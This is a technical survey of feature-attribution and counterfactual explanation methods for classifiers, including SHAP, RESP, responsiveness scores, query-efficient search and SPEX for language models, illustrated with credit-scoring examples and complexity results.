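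Alice's refusal, the example from Bertossi and colleagues, shows how much a score can depend on those weights even when the program and her record stay the same. Suppose Luxembourg is the only birthplace that flips her label. Her COUNTER score for birthplace is then the probability of drawing Luxembourg. That probability might be one in a million if the bank draws birthplaces from its American customers. It is 1/200 if the bank picks evenly from 200 countries, and 1/2 if the bank draws from a branch where half the customers come from Luxembourg.

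Reading the program doesn't tell us which hypothetical inputs to ask about. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, converted a neural network with yes-or-no inputs into a logical circuit and computed exact SHAP scores from the circuit's structure. Their algorithm assumes either that all records are equally likely or that the features are independent. Under the second assumption, someone has to supply the probability of each feature's values, since the circuit doesn't contain them.

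Decision trees are a partial exception. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of TreeSHAP, a SHAP algorithm for tree models, that computes its averages from counts of the training records that reached each end point of the tree. But these counts describe the training data, and a developer could delete them without changing any prediction.

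### Independent draws and observed records

A bank rarely knows the whole population of possible applicants, so it starts from a file of past records. Bertossi and colleagues consider two ways to turn the file into a reference distribution.

The first draws each feature independently, using the frequencies in the file. This covers every combination of values, so there are always hypothetical inputs to query, but it ignores the links between features. It can give a 19-year-old a 30-year credit history. It can even produce contradictory records. Bertossi points out that when each range of the external risk estimate has its own yes-or-no column, as in the FICO model, changing the columns separately can put a person's estimate in two ranges at once, such as 64 to 70 and 76 to 80.

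The second uses only the records in the file. These records describe real people and preserve the links between features, but any record outside the file has a probability of zero. To compute the COUNTER score for age, the bank therefore needs past customers who match the applicant on everything except age, and with dozens of features it will rarely find one.

Bertossi and colleagues prove a limit on how often RESP can work with observed records. Let the file contain N records and let feature j have |D_j| possible values. For a record picked at random from all possible combinations, the probability that some feature has a non-zero RESP score with a contingency of at most c features is no more than

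N × (1 + Σ|D_j|)^(c+1) / Π|D_j|

The proof looks for near neighbours:

1. A non-zero score requires a record in the file that differs from the contingency record in one feature and has the opposite label. The contingency record differs from the original in at most c features, so the file must contain a record within c + 1 changes of the original.
2. Take one record in the file and one set of features that may differ. The chance that a random record matches it on all the other features is the product of |D_j| over the set, divided by the product over all features.
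3. Summed over every set of up to c + 1 features, these chances come to at most (1 + Σ|D_j|)^(c+1) / Π|D_j|.
4. Any of the N records could be the neighbour, so the limit is N times as large.

The example from Bertossi and colleagues has 10,000 records and 30 features with 10 values each, which gives a limit of 10⁴ × 301^(c+1) / 10³⁰. For contingencies of up to eight features, 301⁹ is about 2.03 × 10²², so the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. They print 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too small. The corrected limit is still higher than necessary, because step 3 counts many records more than once. Counting the records within nine changes exactly lowers it to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. An explanation that first requires eight other changes would also be of little use.

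The theorem is less discouraging for real applicants than it seems from these numbers. Nearly all of the 10³⁰ combinations describe nobody, and a real applicant resembles past applicants far more than a random combination does, though we can't tell from the theorem how much more. Bertossi and colleagues call for distributions that are realistic and practical to compute with.

### Ruling out impossible people

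One compromise is to draw features independently and then discard the records that cannot exist. Bertossi does this with logical rules, such as "nobody under 20 has an overdraft above $50,000". If P is the original distribution and χ is the rule, the new probability of a set of records E is

P(E | χ) = P(E and χ) / P(χ)

Records that break the rule get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative weights.

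A single rule can change the ranking of features. Suppose our toy lender knows that nobody with low debts has missed a payment in the past year. This removes (0,1,1) and (0,1,0) and leaves six equally likely records. For the applicant (1,1,1), lowering the debts alone is no longer possible, so redrawing x1 always returns 1 and its COUNTER score falls from 1/2 to 0. Computing RESP now requires a contingency. Clearing the missed payment gives (1,0,1), which the classifier still refuses, and redrawing x1 there leads to a grant half the time. The RESP score of x1 is therefore 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4.

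| RESP score for (1,1,1) | x1: high debts | x2: missed payment | x3: short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight records allowed | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| With the rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

High debts were twice as important as the other two features, and now all three are equal. If the rule is true, the new scores are better because they no longer rely on a person who could not exist. If it is false, they leave out the one change that would have got her the loan. The classifier returns the same label for (0,1,1) either way, so we cannot use queries or source code to find out whether the rule is true.

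### Intervention or conditioning

SHAP holds some features at the applicant's values and redraws the rest, so the explainer must also choose which people to draw from. She can draw from the whole population, which researchers call *intervention*, or only from people who share the held values, which they call *conditioning*. The two methods give the same result when features are independent, as in the fair-coin examples.

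Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a program that has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, and simply returns a. In the population a and b are always equal, and half the people have 1 for both. For a person with a = 1 and b = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Features held at 1 | Intervention | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
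| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when b alone is held fixed. Under intervention, a still varies freely, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Under conditioning, everyone with b = 1 also has a = 1, so the expected output is 1. The SHAP scores are therefore 1/2 for a and 0 for b under intervention, but 1/4 each under conditioning. Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. If a and b agree in 90% of people, conditioning gives 0.3 to a and 0.2 to b.

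Janzing and colleagues consider the score of 1/4 for b a mistake, because the program ignores b. They treat the program as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output. They find an input's effect by intervention, which means setting that input by hand and leaving the others as they usually are. Lundberg and Lee, they note, defined SHAP by conditioning but approximated it by intervention, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately are making it worse. Software has largely adopted intervention, and recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

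They also tested both versions on linear models, including models built from smartphone motion data. The scores from intervention came closer to the correct attribution, which they took to be a feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. But for a linear model that product is what intervention computes, so conditioning could hardly have done better, and the experiment supports intervention less strongly than their causal argument does.

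Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between intervention and conditioning depends on the question. They call intervention "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data", and give an example of each.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then set the top ten to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from intervention. The test again resembles one of the methods, since setting a feature to its average while leaving the others alone is itself an intervention. It matches the question of what to change in the record, although applicants can't change some features, such as age.

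For the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the model left out. A biologist would prefer that ranking, since she cares about the genes rather than the model. But Chen and colleagues did about as well with intervention when they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, whereas the preparation for conditioning took six hours.

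Conditioning may also help an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditioning gave it a non-zero score because it correlates with the inputs. A lender's model could depend on a protected characteristic in the same way. However, an auditor cannot tell from such a score whether a program used the feature. Suppose high debts are more common in one district. Under conditioning, the district would get the same non-zero score for Program C, which reads it and cancels it out, as for Program A, which never reads it.

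Each version has a drawback that the other avoids. Kumar and colleagues note that exact conditioning requires a separate distribution for every set of held features, or 2^d distributions for d features. The resulting scores also depend on which features the explainer lists. If we add a third feature c that always equals a and b, the score of a falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although the program hasn't changed.

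Intervention avoids both problems but requires querying the classifier on combinations of inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third while keeping the other two fixed almost always breaks that relation. A classifier may behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so an explanation based on artificial inputs may not describe how it treats real people.

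These differences may matter less to some users than to theorists. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they replace missing features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, some without an explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate, but explanations made the participants more confident. The participants were judging risk, though. An applicant who wants to know what to change has a different task, and the wrong hypothetical inputs can lead her to waste effort.

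### Changing the record and changing the person

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a person's actual features and the values someone enters into the program. An intervention changes only the entered values, so it requires no knowledge of how features affect one another in the real world. This simplifies the calculation but limits what an applicant can learn from the result.

The toy applicant's missed payment and short history each have a COUNTER score of zero, because COUNTER edits one entry at a time. But if she pays every bill on time for a year, both features can change together. The missed payment will no longer fall within the past year, and her history may also be long enough by then for her to get the loan.

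*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" only for SHAP scores that include features' effects on each other, and "interventional" for those that ignore them. Causal scores require a model of how features influence each other in the world. The classifier's weights do not contain this model, since they only determine how the classifier labels a record whose values are already set.

### Responsiveness scores

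An explanation meant as advice should also exclude changes that the applicant cannot make. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, build these limits into the score. They write them as constraints on the record:

- Age cannot change through the applicant's own action.
- The number of late payments must be a whole number from 0 to 12.
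- Someone without a savings account has a savings balance of zero.
- If the account history grows by some years, age grows with it.

The last constraint is a *downstream effect*, a change in one feature that follows from a change in another. The *responsiveness score* of a feature is the share of feasible changes to it, including their downstream effects, that lead to the desired label:

μ_j(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = desired label | a is a feasible change to feature j)

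In their example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model accepts her with two or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, while age scores 0. Once someone has supplied the constraints, computing these scores takes only queries.

For the toy applicant, high debts score 1 and the other two features score 0 if we ignore downstream effects. If a longer history also means that the missed payment has expired, the short history scores 1 as well.

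Extra limits on what a person can change sometimes raise the score. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, her only option is to go from three loans to two, and her score rises from 2/3 to 1. The scores are therefore not always upper bounds, though Cheon and colleagues describe them that way because real people face more limits than the researchers encode.

They tested the scores on three public credit datasets. For each they trained a logistic regression and two models made of many decision trees, then listed up to four features for every person the model refused. They chose the features by responsiveness, by SHAP, or by LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the person's record. They also tried versions of SHAP and LIME that skip features nobody can change. The results for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused, were:

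| | FICO | German credit | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feasible change gets the loan | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Only a change to several features does | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| A change to one feature does | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| SHAP lists at least one such feature | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| SHAP without unchangeable features does | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |

SHAP listed no useful feature for 77.3% of the people refused in the FICO data, but most of them had none to list. Among the 41.0% of refused people who had one, SHAP listed one for about 55%. The equivalent share was 73% in the largest dataset and zero in the German one. Skipping features that people cannot change raised the shares to 72% in FICO, 92% in the largest dataset and 47% in the German one, so much of the problem came from features such as age.

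Lists based on responsiveness contained only useful features, but this follows from how the researchers chose the features. These lists also leave out everyone who needs to change several features at once. RESP can score those features using a contingency, though it ignores whether the applicant could make the changes. The figures in the first row do not depend on the explanation method and are perhaps more important. For one of the tree-based models on the FICO data, 53.1% of rejected applicants could not have got the loan through any feasible change, so any list of things to improve would have misled them.

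Knowing that a feature is useful to change may not be enough without also knowing how much to change it and in which direction. In a version of the largest dataset with continuous values, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have accepted her at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, a change in income would secure the loan only if it was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included a feature that would reliably produce the desired decision once it moved past some threshold in the expected direction.

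Experts may disagree about the constraints, such as whether an applicant can double her savings in a year. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating the test under each set of assumptions. If the applicant has almost no chance of a different label under any of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the results differ, more queries to the classifier won't resolve the disagreement, and the experts need to find out what applicants can actually do.

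## How many queries an explanation needs

Once an auditor has settled which hypothetical inputs matter, she has to run the classifier on them, and there may be far too many. Take a credit model with 23 features, like the one for the FICO data, and suppose that each feature has eight possible values. The number of ways to alter one applicant's record is:

| Features changed | Calculation | Hypothetical inputs |
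|---|---|---|
| One | 23 features × 7 | 161 |
| Two | 253 pairs × 7² | 12,397 |
| Three | 1,771 triples × 7³ | 607,453 |
| Any number | 8²³ | about 5.9 × 10²⁰ |

For COUNTER, the auditor queries every value of each feature once and weights the outputs afterwards, so scoring all 23 features takes 161 queries, plus one for the original record. RESP often needs no more queries, because most features already have a non-zero COUNTER score, according to Bertossi and colleagues. For the others, she has to try contingencies. A contingency of one feature means changing two features in all, which raises the total to as many as 12,559 queries, and contingencies of two features raise it to as many as 620,012. She can skip any group in which every feature already has a score, but she generally has to start again for the next applicant because the record is different.

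For SHAP, the number of queries depends on the reference distribution. If the features are independent, an exact calculation for an unknown classifier may need all 5.9 × 10²⁰ outputs. If the auditor uses only the records in a file, she needs one query per record and can reuse the outputs for every applicant. The FICO experiment therefore needed only 1,975 queries, one for each test record.

### The card-fraud study

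Bertossi and colleagues ran into both problems in a second experiment, on 284,807 credit card transactions with 30 numerical features. A logistic regression flagged 846 of the 28,481 test transactions as fraudulent. The features had so many distinct values that RESP needed a great deal of computation and SHAP had almost no matching transactions to average over. The researchers therefore divided each feature's values into ranges that held equal numbers of transactions, and varied the number of ranges.

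| Ranges per feature | Time for RESP | Time for SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 4 minutes | not reported |
| 100 | not reported | unfinished after 24 hours |
| 500 | about 11 hours | over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | not reported | 17 minutes |

RESP slowed down because finer ranges create more hypothetical inputs. With 10 ranges, a transaction has 270 single changes and 35,235 double changes. With 500 ranges, it has 14,970 single changes and about 108 million double changes. Bertossi and colleagues attribute most of the 11 hours to the double changes. But the running time grew roughly 165-fold while the number of double changes grew about 3,000-fold, so the program probably needed contingencies for only some of the features. The features that most often came first were much the same with 10 ranges as with 500, so the extra hours added little.

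SHAP became faster with finer ranges because it used the transactions in the file. To find the expected label when some features are held fixed, the program looks up the transactions that share those values. It adds features to the held set one at a time and stops as soon as all the matching transactions have the same label. With 8,000 ranges, only three or four test transactions fall in each range, so the program can stop almost immediately. With 100 ranges, about 285 fall in each, and the program has to work through many more sets of features. This extra work requires no additional queries. The fastest runs were also the least useful, because with so few matching transactions the scores no longer singled out particular features.

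### Finding the nearest counterfactual

An applicant may not need a score for every feature, only the smallest change that would get her the loan. To find it, an auditor can try every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on until the label flips. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this ball search and offers a method that needs fewer queries for *monotone* classifiers. A classifier is monotone if raising a feature can only push the label in one direction. The toy credit model is monotone, since an additional warning sign never turns a refusal into a grant.

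Monotonicity already reduces the number of queries ball search needs, because the auditor has to try only the most favourable value of each feature. For the 23-feature model, the counts for changing one, two and three features fall from 161, 12,397 and 607,453 to 23, 253 and 1,771. With 1,000 features, there are still 166 million triples to try.

In an extreme case, changing many features at once can take far fewer queries than ball search. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features and refuses an applicant exactly when one particular feature is 1. The auditor doesn't know which feature it is, and the applicant's record is all ones. Ball search may need 1,000 queries to find it. But if the auditor sets 500 features to 0 at once, she can tell from the label which half contains the decisive feature. If she keeps halving the group that contains it, she finds it within ten queries.

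The halving works because she queries records that look nothing like the applicant's. Blanc and colleagues prove that a *local search* cannot match it. Such a search starts at the applicant's record, and each new query changes one feature of a record it has already tried. In the worst case, q such queries find the feature with a probability of at most q/1,000.

Most classifiers depend on more than one feature. Blanc and colleagues measure the difficulty of explaining them by *sensitivity*. The sensitivity at a record is the number of features that could each flip its label if changed alone. The classifier's sensitivity, S, is the highest value at any record. In the toy model, only x1 can flip the label of (1,1,1), but either x1 or x2 can flip the label of (1,1,0). No record has three such features, so S = 2. A classifier that refuses anyone with at least 12 of 23 warning signs has a sensitivity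 of 12.

The algorithm treats the classifier as a decision tree but works out only the branches it needs, which is why Blanc and colleagues call the tree *implicit*. For the toy applicant (1,1,1) it could run as follows:

1. Find a small *certificate*, a set of features that is sufficient to fix the label of at least one record, such as {x1, x2}. The search for a certificate uses large jumps like the halving above.
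2. Ask for those features in turn and follow the applicant's answers, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.
3. Check whether the label is now settled by querying the record with all remaining features at 0 and again with all of them at 1. Both (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) lead to a refusal. Since the classifier is monotone, nothing in between can differ, and the branch ends. If the two labels had differed, the algorithm would have looked for another certificate among the remaining features.
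4. Depart from the branch once. Any single change that flips the label must involve a feature on the branch, because changing other features leaves the applicant on the same branch with the same label. Setting x1 to 0 leads to a grant, so (0,1,1) is a nearest counterfactual.
5. If no single departure had worked, allow two. Setting x2 to 0 leaves the label open, so the tree asks for x3, and setting that to 0 as well gives (1,0,0), another grant.

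Using the tree leaves fewer possibilities to check because its branches are short. In a tree 20 levels deep, changing no more than two of the applicant's features can lead to at most 211 branches, while a record with 1,000 yes-or-no features can have one or two of them changed in 500,500 ways.

Let d be the number of features and Δ the number of changes in the nearest counterfactual. Blanc and colleagues compare the methods as follows, where O(Δ) means at most a constant times Δ and Ω means at least a constant times the quantity in brackets:

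| Method | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Ball search | d^O(Δ) |
| Implicit decision tree | S^O(Δ) × log d |
| Any method at all | at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) |

The last row follows from two facts. First, q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, so picking one feature out of d takes about log d answers. Second, among all the combinations of Δ features from S candidates, there can be just one that flips the label when changed, and each query tests at most one combination. With S = 20 and Δ = 3 there are 1,140 combinations, and even a 50% chance of success takes at least 569 queries.

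The new method is clearly better when a classifier has thousands of features and low sensitivity. It may not be better for 23 features, because the bound does not specify the constants in its exponent and ball search needs only 2,047 queries to cover up to three changes. When features have more than two values, the new method returns the features to change but does not list every value that would work. It also requires knowing that the classifier is monotone, which an auditor with queries alone generally cannot establish without trying every input. The developers of the FICO credit model knew that it was monotone in some features because they had built it that way.

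If the classifier returns a numerical score, each query can reveal more. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) used these scores in a search by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far, then queries the record predicted to improve most on the best one found. In a test with two features, the search located the target region after seven or eight queries. On a dataset of personal incomes, it did better on average than three other search methods. But random guessing was also competitive on that dataset, and did better than a search that followed gradients estimated from queries.

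### How LIME and KernelSHAP choose their queries

Methods that score features, rather than find counterfactuals, usually save queries by sampling. A program draws a *mask*, which marks which features to keep and which to hide. It replaces the hidden values with a baseline, such as the average in the data, and queries the classifier. After many masks, it fits a formula to the classifier's outputs that adds up one number for each kept feature. These numbers are the explanation. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, describe both LIME and KernelSHAP this way. The two methods differ in which masks they draw and how they fit the formula.

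LIME draws masks almost uniformly, so most of them hide about half the features. It then fits a sparse formula, in which most features get a coefficient of zero. KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps s of n features the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of masks of that size. It then finds the scores that minimise the weighted squared error. With every mask included, the result is exactly the SHAP score, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes in its summary of the method. In the toy model, the six masks that keep one or two features all have equal weight. Fitting them to the expected labels worked out earlier, with the scores fixed to add up to 5/8, gives 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 again.

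A model with 23 features has 8,388,608 masks, so KernelSHAP has to sample. The weights help, since 28% of the total weight falls on the 46 masks that keep or hide a single feature. But each mask may need more than one query. If the program fills in the hidden values from each of 100 reference records instead of one baseline, 1,000 masks take 100,000 queries.

Another way to estimate SHAP scores is to sample orders of the features. The program picks a random reference record and a random order, then switches the record's features to the applicant's values one by one in that order. For 23 features, this takes 24 queries and gives one contribution for each feature, however many values the features have. The average of a feature's contributions over many orders approaches its SHAP score under intervention. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many queries.

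### A minimum that no method can beat

Suppose an auditor wants to identify the five features that matter out of 1,000. There are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. If the classifier returns only a yes or no label, q queries can distinguish at most 2^q sets. Since 2⁴² is about 4.4 trillion, she needs at least 43 queries. With 42, she would name the right set at most about 53% of the time if all sets were equally likely.

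Naming k of d features takes log₂ C(d, k) bits, which is 42.9 here. A label provides at most one bit, so the auditor needs at least 43 queries. Most labels provide less, because the auditor can often guess them. If only one altered record in a hundred gets a different label, a label provides at most 0.081 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 530 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin extend this reasoning to numerical outputs. They compare the explanation to a message and the queries to a noisy telephone line, or *query channel*. In their main model, the output is the sum of the effects of the features that the mask keeps, plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance σ². If V is the variance of the sum without the noise, one query conveys at most

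½ × log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits

They prove that if naming the features requires more bits per query than the channel can carry, every method's probability of making a mistake approaches 1 as the problem grows.

They tested the theory with 12 simulated features, of which two had an effect. There are 66 possible pairs, so naming the right one takes 6.04 bits. They gave the same simulated outputs to three methods:

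- An exhaustive method, which fits all 66 pairs and picks the best, went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding close to the number of queries that the theory predicts.
- A sparse fit like LIME's needed more queries.
- An ordinary fit of all 12 features, like KernelSHAP's, needed the most.

With some numbers of queries, then, the outputs contained enough information to identify the pair but the common methods still got it wrong.

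The theory is more reliable for setting a minimum number of queries than for predicting how many are enough, because its limit also counts information about the size of the effects. In the 12-feature model, querying the record with nothing hidden gives 3.8 bits about the effects, but none of that information helps identify which two features are active, because the sum of the effects has the same distribution for every pair. Adding up the bits would therefore wrongly suggest that two such queries are enough.

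In a second experiment, the researchers divided a photograph of an astronaut into pieces and hid random selections of them. Instead of a trained classifier, they used a formula that added noise to the total brightness of the face, so they knew which pieces mattered. With 300 queries, the explanation located the face well when there were far fewer than 150 pieces, but became much worse as the number of pieces approached 300. In an illustration with 800 queries, using about 60 pieces gave a clear result, while treating some 10,000 pixels separately gave a useless one.

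This is partly because finer pieces make the message longer. If the face covers a tenth of the picture, naming 6 pieces out of 60 takes about 26 bits, but naming 1,000 pixels out of 10,000 takes about 4,700, or nearly six bits per query. However, the drop near 300 pieces could also occur simply because a linear fit cannot determine more than 300 unknown numbers from 300 equations. The experiment supports using coarse pieces when queries are scarce, but it is weak evidence for the information limit.

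Real classifiers also break the assumption that effects add up. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated this by adding interactions between pairs of features. Both linear methods succeeded with random noise alone once it was low enough, but they kept making mistakes when interactions were strong, even without noise.

### Combinations of words in language models

Interactions are especially common in text. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although only the combination is positive. Listing every combination is impractical, since 100 words have over 75 million sets of five. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's output usually depends on only a few combinations, and designed the masks to find those.

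SPEX writes the output under every mask as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. It then picks masks that mix the terms into groups, so that most groups contain at most one large term. To identify that term, it repeats the queries with systematic shifts in the masks, using a code that engineers developed to correct errors in digital messages. The number of queries is approximately

C × 2^b × t × log₂ n

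where n is the number of words or other inputs, and Kang and colleagues set C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For 100 inputs this gives about 25,500, and for 1,000 about 38,300, so ten times as many inputs cost only half as much again.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting formula predicted the model's output when they masked random inputs. On long texts, it was up to about 20% more accurate than methods that score inputs separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top combination of three matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But SPEX fails if the output depends on many combinations, and they concede that it may still need too many queries for many uses.

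Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. Their method needs about a tenth as many. They noticed that when a combination of inputs matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. In two tasks, removing one input from an important combination left a set that was also important over 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the language model on random masks, fits a collection of small decision trees to the outputs, and reads the important combinations off the trees. About 200 terms are enough to describe the output well.

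The ProxySPEX tests used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n masks, where n is the number of words, or 9,216 to 36,864 queries for a text of 512 words. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the masked outputs 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit. Including calculation time, it was about three times as fast as SPEX with a small model and five times as fast with a larger one. It does worse when a large combination matters but its parts do not.

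The terms also yield SHAP scores without further queries. If F(T) is the term for a set T, a feature's SHAP score is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets of odd size that contain the feature. In the toy model, the odd-sized sets containing x1 are {x1}, with F = −15/64, and {x1, x2, x3}, with F = 1/64. The formula gives −2 × (−15/64 + 1/192) = 11/24, as before.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a language model, by switching off some of its attention heads (components that pass information between words) and measuring its accuracy. This requires white-box access, but the algorithm treats the heads just as it treats words. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so the 5,000 for each group of layers took about two and a half hours on one specialised chip.

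These methods still need wider testing. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human judgments, because people marked a plain list of relevant text while SPEX returns combinations. Masking also raises the problem of artificial inputs again, since a text full of gaps is unlike most of what a language model processes.

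### What the queries cost

A bank that runs its own classifier pays for queries only in computing time. A company that uses somebody else's model to label complaints or job applications usually pays for each call, and the provider may limit the number of calls per minute. Prices and limits differ between providers, and longer texts cost more. As an illustration, suppose that a call costs a tenth of a cent and the provider accepts 500 a minute:

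| Explanation of one record | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTER, 23 features with 8 values | 162 | $0.16 | 20 seconds |
| RESP, contingencies of up to one feature | 12,559 | $13 | 25 minutes |
| RESP, contingencies of up to two features | 620,012 | $620 | 21 hours |
| SPEX, 100 inputs | about 20,000 | $20 | 40 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, 100 inputs | about 2,000 | $2 | 4 minutes |

These sums are small for one disputed decision but add up over many. At the same rates, RESP with contingencies of up to one feature would cost about $12,800 for the 1,020 high-risk people in the FICO data and take nearly 18 days. The time also depends on whether queries can be sent in parallel. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so a user can send them in parallel up to the provider's limit. With the implicit decision tree, the next query often depends on the previous answer, so the user has to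 send those queries one at a time.

Explaining a language model can take even more queries because the model may label the same text differently on different runs. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. To estimate such a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, a user may need to run the same input 385 times. Repeating each of the 162 queries for COUNTER that many times would take more than 62,000 queries.

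Kang and colleagues avoided this by using the probabilities that the interface reported for the words "True" and "False", which give the model's preference in a single call. Users cannot do this if their provider returns only the chosen word. They found that the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because the same words appear in the original puzzle.

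Random outputs can also make SHAP scores add up to the wrong total. Along every order of features, each expected output except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that this cancellation can fail if the program reruns the model each time, because the two values may differ. Storing and reusing each output restores the cancellation, but the stored output may still not be typical of the model.

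A provider may also replace the model during a long run. Suppose the old version refused an applicant and the new one would accept her unaltered record. Every altered record that the auditor queries after the switch may then look like a counterfactual, even if the alteration had no effect. Kang and colleagues reduced this risk by requesting a dated version of GPT-4o mini. Where a provider offers no fixed versions, the auditor can resubmit the original record at intervals. If a normally consistent model changes its output for that record, the auditor should discard the run. Even if the output stays the same, the provider may have changed how the model labels other records.

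## How access to internals changes the computing time

Explaining a classifier takes time beyond the queries themselves, because the outputs still have to be combined into scores. For SHAP, that means averaging over every set of features. A developer who can read the classifier can sometimes skip most of this work, but only if the internals have a structure that an algorithm can use. Computing exact SHAP scores for a decision tree takes very little time. But for some formulas short enough to print on a page, nobody has found a method that stays practical as the number of features grows.

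### A readable formula can still be hard

The toy classifier, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), joins conditions with AND. Each condition requires one feature, or at least one of two features, to be 1, and none uses NOT. Logicians call this a monotone formula with two variables per clause. It is easy to explain with three features, but Bertossi and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores for such formulas is in general *#P-hard* when the features are independent, even with access to the whole formula.

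#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. A computer can quickly check any proposed solution, and the task is to count all the correct ones. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. "Fast" here means *polynomial time*: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Most researchers believe that #P-hard problems have no such method, but nobody has proved it.

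Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a town wants to place guards at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Placing a guard at every corner works, but counting all the arrangements that work is #P-hard. This is the same as counting the records that a monotone formula labels 1, with one feature for each corner and one clause for each street.

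Bertossi and colleagues connect this problem to SHAP in three steps:

1. Take any such formula and the record in which every feature is 1. Every clause holds, so the label is 1.
2. The SHAP scores for this record add up to 1 minus the average label over all records.
3. Subtracting their sum from 1 therefore gives the share of records with the label 1, and multiplying that share by 2^n gives their number.

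In the toy model, the SHAP scores add up to 5/8, so the share of records refused is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. With eight records, that makes three refusals, which matches the table. A fast method for computing SHAP scores would therefore also be a fast method for counting refusals.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, credit Van den Broeck and colleagues with showing the converse. If the features are independent and we can quickly compute a model's average output, we can also quickly compute its SHAP scores.

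Approximation does not always solve the problem. The toy classifier can also take the form (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3). For formulas of this kind, Arenas and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses random sampling, can reliably make the relative error as small as a user wants or tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling orders of features still gives a small absolute error, which is enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.1, but not 0.0002 from 0.0001.

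### Circuits that make averages easy

Arenas and colleagues also identify a large class of models for which SHAP takes only polynomial time. These are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties:

- The circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs to each AND gate have no features in common.
- It is *deterministic* if no record makes two inputs to the same OR gate true.

If the features are independent, an AND gate's probability of outputting 1 is then the product of its inputs' probabilities, and an OR gate's is the sum of its inputs' probabilities.

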